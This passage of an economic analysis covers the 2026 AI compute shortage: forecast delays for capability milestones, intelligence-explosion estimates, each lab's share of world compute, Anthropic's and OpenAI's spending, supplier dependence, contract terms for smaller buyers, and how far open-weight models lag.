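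If the higher estimate is right, AI systems doing research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If the lower one is right, an explosion would require progress to make further progress so much easier that human researchers alone could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

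Their data can't show which version is right. They had no direct figures for research compute at most labs, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. Patel estimates the reverse, that labs use five times as much compute for research as for developing released models. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version, so that version's very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it.

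*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two ways that better algorithms affect further algorithmic progress. They can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with research. A shortage of human labor, experimental compute or inference compute can weaken the AI's contribution to research, while a shortage of training compute can limit how capable the AI becomes.

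*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on labor. In its model, better technology lets a lab do more AI research with each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks still left to people can slow all the others. The model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it can show when AI can replace human researchers but not whether that would help a lab with too few chips.

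OpenAI's experience fits the idea that some parts of research limit the rest. Its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen, but they failed at about three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it doubted that overall progress would speed up as much. More experiments also need more compute. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, around when its compute growth may start to slow.

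### Faster progress in late 2026

AI models improved unusually quickly in the second half of 2026, despite the shortage. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it stood at 162.5 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On that trend, it would have reached about 168 by November 9. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that day, about six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it.

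Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. The scores are also imprecise, with a 90% range of about 159 to 166 for Fable 5. High benchmark scores don't always mean a model can do a person's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

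The record shows that a lab can make fast progress while it is short of compute. But the labs' compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Better algorithms, more training compute or help from AI agents could each have contributed to the progress.

Efficiency gains should continue to help, but they vary too much to predict precisely. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on that level. These gains reduce the compute needed to serve customers and run internal agents. They help less with training a more capable model than any before it, since no one yet knows how to do that with little compute.

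### How much to change a forecast

The 2026 shortage is not a good reason to push back the dates of milestones forecast for 2027. On Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic will stay on the fourfold trend through 2027. On OpenAI's own targets, a milestone that the trend puts at the end of 2027 would come two to seven months late. Five months of unexpected progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index could offset most of that delay.

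Forecasters who have assumed that compute grows fourfold a year should assume two- to threefold growth from 2028. The table shows how much this delays a milestone that the old trend puts at the end of 2029. It assumes that compute in Patel's figures doubles each year after 2029, and that OpenAI's compute keeps growing by about 80% a year after 2030.

| Growth in compute | Delay if algorithms keep their pace | Delay if algorithms slow with compute |
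|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast, with the two labs taking half of new capacity from 2028 | 6 months | 1.3 years |
| OpenAI's targets for 2027 and 2030 | 1 year | 3.2 years |

A delay of about one year seems a reasonable central estimate. The three-year delay is less likely than the others because OpenAI has tended to raise its targets and algorithmic progress probably won't slow in full proportion to compute. The delay should be longer for milestones that the old trend puts in the 2030s, because actual compute will keep falling further behind that trend.

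Automated research is the main reason to expect a shorter delay, or none. If AI systems that do research can make up for limited experiments, progress could speed up even as compute growth slows. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates don't clearly show how likely this is, so it makes more sense to forecast this case separately than to average it with the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined capacity at the end of 2027 will help show which path they are on. Patel's forecast implies about 34 GW, while OpenAI's target implies about 24 GW if Anthropic is the same size by then. If the total is closer to 24 GW, growth will already have slowed, and forecasts for 2029 should move later by more than a year.

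## Who gains and who loses from scarce compute

At the end of 2025, each of the leading labs probably used less than 15% of the world's AI compute. The last column of the table divides Epoch AI's latest estimates of each lab's compute, published in September 2026, by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in use worldwide.

| Lab | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
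|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs used a little under 40% of the AI compute in operation. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were working, and every share in the table should be a third higher. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs used only about 16%. The rest of the two companies' compute ran recommendation systems and other products or served Google's cloud customers.

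The ranges are wide enough that the actual order could be different. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab may have had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

It is less clear how far Anthropic trailed OpenAI in compute. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI had reason to understate its rival's compute. Epoch AI also counts the compute that Amazon and Google use to sell Claude, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves out what Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Including Microsoft's could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. With the full 25% increase, Anthropic would have had about 55% as much compute as OpenAI, rather than 68%.

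### Anthropic's spending is catching up

A November analysis by You found that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it spent in all of 2025. Its 2025 spending was 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion.

Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That puts the nine-month total at about $18.8 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will spend about $29 billion in 2026, or 57% of the $50 billion OpenAI expects to spend. At the two companies' recent growth rates, Anthropic's spending would match OpenAI's in 2028.

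The two labs' combined spending in 2026 would be about $79 billion. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) put their own forecast at nearly $65 billion, so they have probably taken more of the market than they planned.

Anthropic's compute has grown more slowly than its spending. About half of its third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending went on expensive short-term capacity, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. If that capacity cost $25 million to $40 million per megawatt per year, the range Dylan Patel gives for SpaceX's recent sales, and the rest cost $12.5 million, then half of the money bought only a quarter to a third of the capacity.

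### The argument that two labs will outbid everyone

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing capacity by the end of 2028. He explained why in August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. The argument has four steps:

1. The labs with the best models earn the most from each chip. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, while a megawatt usually rents for $10 million to $15 million.
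2. These labs can therefore pay more than other companies, some of which will earn more by renting out their chips than by using them.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic take a growing share of new capacity. Patel puts it at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, and thinks it could reach 70% to 80% in 2028.
4. With more compute, the labs build better models, which earn even more from each chip.

The conclusion depends on the 2028 figure. If the two labs never take more than half of a year's new compute, they can't end up with more than half of the total, however good the new chips are. On Patel's forecasts, taking half of the new capacity in 2028 would give them about 40% of the world's computing capacity. Taking three-quarters would give them a little over half. (This assumes that new chips do a third more computing per watt each year.)

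Patel doubts that the labs could get so much capacity at current prices. He thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much. Even at $25 million, three-quarters of the 70 GW he expects the world to add in 2028 would cost $1.3 trillion a year.

That is roughly nine to ten times the two labs' combined annualized revenue in late 2026. In November, Parekh put Anthropic's at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, though news reports in December put OpenAI's at about $50 billion. If their combined revenue quadrupled each year, it would reach $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion by late 2028, enough to pay for the new capacity. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $520 billion to $600 billion, and the labs would need enormous loans.

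Fourfold growth has precedents. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two labs' combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. But growth slowed in the autumn. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) estimates that AI industry revenue was growing about 43% a quarter. Anthropic was growing only slightly faster, and OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, so the two labs' combined share of AI revenue had probably stopped rising. They can't keep outbidding other companies unless it rises again.

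Patel said in August that the labs would earn less from each chip if safety concerns or regulation kept them from releasing their best models. He noted that OpenAI was already holding back a model called Astra. In late September, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its revenue was flat for the next two months.

Other companies can also pay high prices. Google has rented capacity from SpaceX, and Patel's interviewer put the price at $40 million per megawatt. Google's profits are large enough to afford that even if its models earn less per chip than Anthropic's.

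### Whether compute decided which lab led

In April, OpenAI wrote to investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, Axios reported. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that underestimating demand would probably hurt Anthropic.

Anthropic lost some customers to outages and had to rent expensive short-term capacity, but it still overtook OpenAI in revenue. Its annualized revenue was $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

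The lab with the most compute doesn't always earn the most. One reason is that OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. But compute still matters. Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million, while OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. Anthropic would probably have earned more in 2026 if it had not run short.

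xAI is a better example of a lab that compute alone could not help. At the end of 2025 it had about half as much as Anthropic, but it leased out Colossus 1 because Grok had too few users. The lease still supports part of Patel's argument, because the chips went to a lab that could earn more from them.

Google and Meta also show that owning chips is not enough to put a firm ahead. Each owned more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented. But in May, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents and that Meta was still trying to catch up. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepMind and Meta's lab probably used no more compute than OpenAI did.

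Google could change that by giving DeepMind more of its compute. If DeepMind got all 4 million of Google's working H100-equivalents, it would have more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That would mean breaking contracts with cloud customers and leaving Google's own products short of compute, but Google could shift some of its compute gradually. This is a serious problem for Patel's forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy compute that Google refuses to sell.

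Compute limited how much the leading labs could sell in 2026, but it did not determine which of them led. Their models were also about equally good by the end of the year. Parekh scores both labs at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Suppliers with more power and fewer customers

SpaceX gained more from the shortage than most suppliers. In October it reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. It could charge high prices because it had already built its data centers when Anthropic needed them. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion to build and earns $40 million per megawatt a year, it pays for itself in 15 months, before running costs. At a more typical $12.5 million, it takes four years.

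Most cloud companies can't wait for prices like these because they need loans to build, and lenders want a signed customer first. The lab therefore agrees on a price before the data center exists, when the cloud company still needs the contract. Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Only companies that can pay for construction themselves, such as SpaceX and Meta, can build first and then rent to the highest bidder.

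Large suppliers also have an advantage. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) argues that Anthropic chose SpaceX over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius because SpaceX could offer a larger block of chips in one place. IDC also sees the deal as good for Nvidia. Anthropic already used Google's and Amazon's chips heavily, but it rented Nvidia GPUs when it needed a lot of capacity quickly.

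The hyperscalers gained large, long contracts. Kahn reports that Anthropic's October prospectus listed at least $475 billion in commitments to cloud companies, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. All four develop their own AI models, so about 82% of the money will go to Anthropic's competitors. But Sean points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft receive the money only as they deliver the capacity.

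These suppliers also depend heavily on two customers:

- OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
- Anthropic probably used about 58% of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates.
- Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from cloud companies.

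If Anthropic cut back, Amazon would have to find other users for more than half of those Trainium2 chips, and many of those users would first need to adapt their software. Nvidia's chips would be easier to rent to someone else.

Some suppliers have increased their risk by investing in their customers. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's GPUs, according to *Anthropic OpenAI fight for compute*. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April and may add up to $20 billion. These investments help secure orders, but if a lab fails, the supplier loses both its customer and its investment.

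Anthropic is in better financial health than its reported third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion suggests. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes most of that loss to computing costs. But Anthropic's operating loss, which already includes compute spending, was only $567 million, so nearly all of the net loss must have come from items outside its normal operations. OpenAI's operating loss was far larger, so its suppliers have more reason to worry than Anthropic's.

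Azhar thinks the smaller cloud companies are the most vulnerable. He expects Democratic gains in the midterm elections to make data centers more expensive to build, which would favor the hyperscalers because they can best afford it. That seems likely, although CoreWeave arranged new financing in November after good quarterly results.

### Higher prices and longer contracts for smaller buyers

Startups, universities and other small buyers compete for the chips the big labs have not reserved. For them, CoreWeave's move from one-year to three-year contracts can matter more than its higher prices.

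At the spot prices The Decoder reported, a startup renting 500 Blackwell chips would have paid $12 million for a one-year contract in February, at $2.75 per chip per hour, and $54 million for a three-year contract in April, at $4.08. Contract prices usually differ from spot prices, but a longer term still increases the total commitment. Many startups can't be sure they will exist in three years, and few have other uses for the chips if their product fails.

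Small companies that resell AI services would suffer if Patel is right about prices. He says it is still fairly easy to make money by renting a rack of GPUs, downloading Moonshot's Kimi model and selling access to it through OpenRouter. That works when compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, but if the labs push the price to $25 million, many of these businesses will have to charge more or close. A company that signed a long contract before prices rose would gain, because it could keep its costs low or sublet its chips at a profit.

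Companies that mainly use AI models may not lose much. Patel thinks users have kept most of the value the models create. His example is Meta, which was once rumored to provide as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. He believes Meta earned far more by using the models to improve its advertising systems than Anthropic earned from selling them, but he gives no figures. A small company that gains less from each token would be hurt sooner by a price rise.

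Nvidia has tried to keep the market from becoming too concentrated. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said that Jensen Huang was financing smaller cloud companies for this reason. *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, by 龙, explains the reasoning more fully. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Nvidia would be in trouble if they and a few other giants built all the data centers. Each GPU that Nvidia sells to CoreWeave or Crusoe today makes Google's and Amazon's chips less important later.

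Huang resigned in November, but his successor will have the same commercial reasons to support smaller cloud companies. That support may do little for small buyers. CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so even if Nvidia sells its chips to many cloud companies, a few labs can still use most of them.

### Open-weight developers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented chips. These models become more attractive when frontier labs raise prices or limit use. By August, they handled 75% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They are nearly as good as the closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

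In June, *The Epoch Brief* reported that researchers Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards had found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of about four months since January. Comparing Raschka's estimate with the earlier one doesn't show that open-weight models are catching up, because Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis and the earlier estimate used the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The makers of these models have far less compute than their American competitors. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 MW each, while Anthropic will have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026, which is 25 to 50 times as much. A lab whose compute quadruples every year needs 2.3 to 2.8 years to grow that much. If compute alone determined the quality of a model, Moonshot would be years behind instead of three months.

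Several things may explain why Chinese labs aren't further behind. Even Anthropic pre-trained Mythos on less than 200 megawatts, so a much smaller lab can attempt a large training run if it does fewer experiments. Chinese labs can learn from the answers of stronger models and from other labs' published methods. They also need less compute to serve customers, because other companies can run their models. Benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is, but probably not by years.

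Patel thinks the difference in compute doesn't matter much yet, but it could if AI systems take over more of the research. The labs with the most chips could then run far more automated researchers and experiments. The American rule on remote access to chips may widen the gap sooner, since Moonshot expects longer waits between major releases if it loses its overseas compute.

Open-weight developers also have trouble paying for compute, even when their models are popular. When another company sells access to a downloaded model, the developer may earn little or nothing from it, while Anthropic can spend its revenue from Claude on more chips. Scarce chips also make open-weight models more expensive to run. Amazon has an advantage because it owns large data centers and can earn money when cloud customers run Ergo in them. If compute stays scarce, companies like Amazon may become more important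 makers of open-weight models.

### How to measure concentration

Several figures would show whether OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling away from other companies.

| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of rising concentration | Sign of falling concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labs' share of world compute | 15% to 20% at the end of 2025 | It passes 25% | It drops below 15% |
| Their share of new capacity | About 30% in 2026 | It reaches 40% or more in 2027 | It drops below their share of existing compute |
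| Rent on long contracts | $10 million to $15 million per megawatt | Labs pay much more, and smaller buyers drop out | Prices fall, and smaller buyers can get one-year terms |
| How far open-weight models lag | Three months for the best Chinese model, six for the best American one | The gap grows on the same index | The gap shrinks on the same index |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of world compute should rise in 2026. If their compute grew fourfold while the world's grew 2.6-fold, the latest yearly rate from Epoch AI, their share would rise by about half, to between 23% and 31%. Their share of new capacity shows changes sooner, because older chips don't affect it. Both estimates should count who uses the chips as well as who owns them, since the two labs own very few.

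Total compute figures also don't show how much of its compute each lab uses for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. If OpenAI, Google and Meta published comparable figures, outsiders could see whether one lab was gaining a large lead in research while the labs' total capacity stayed about equal.
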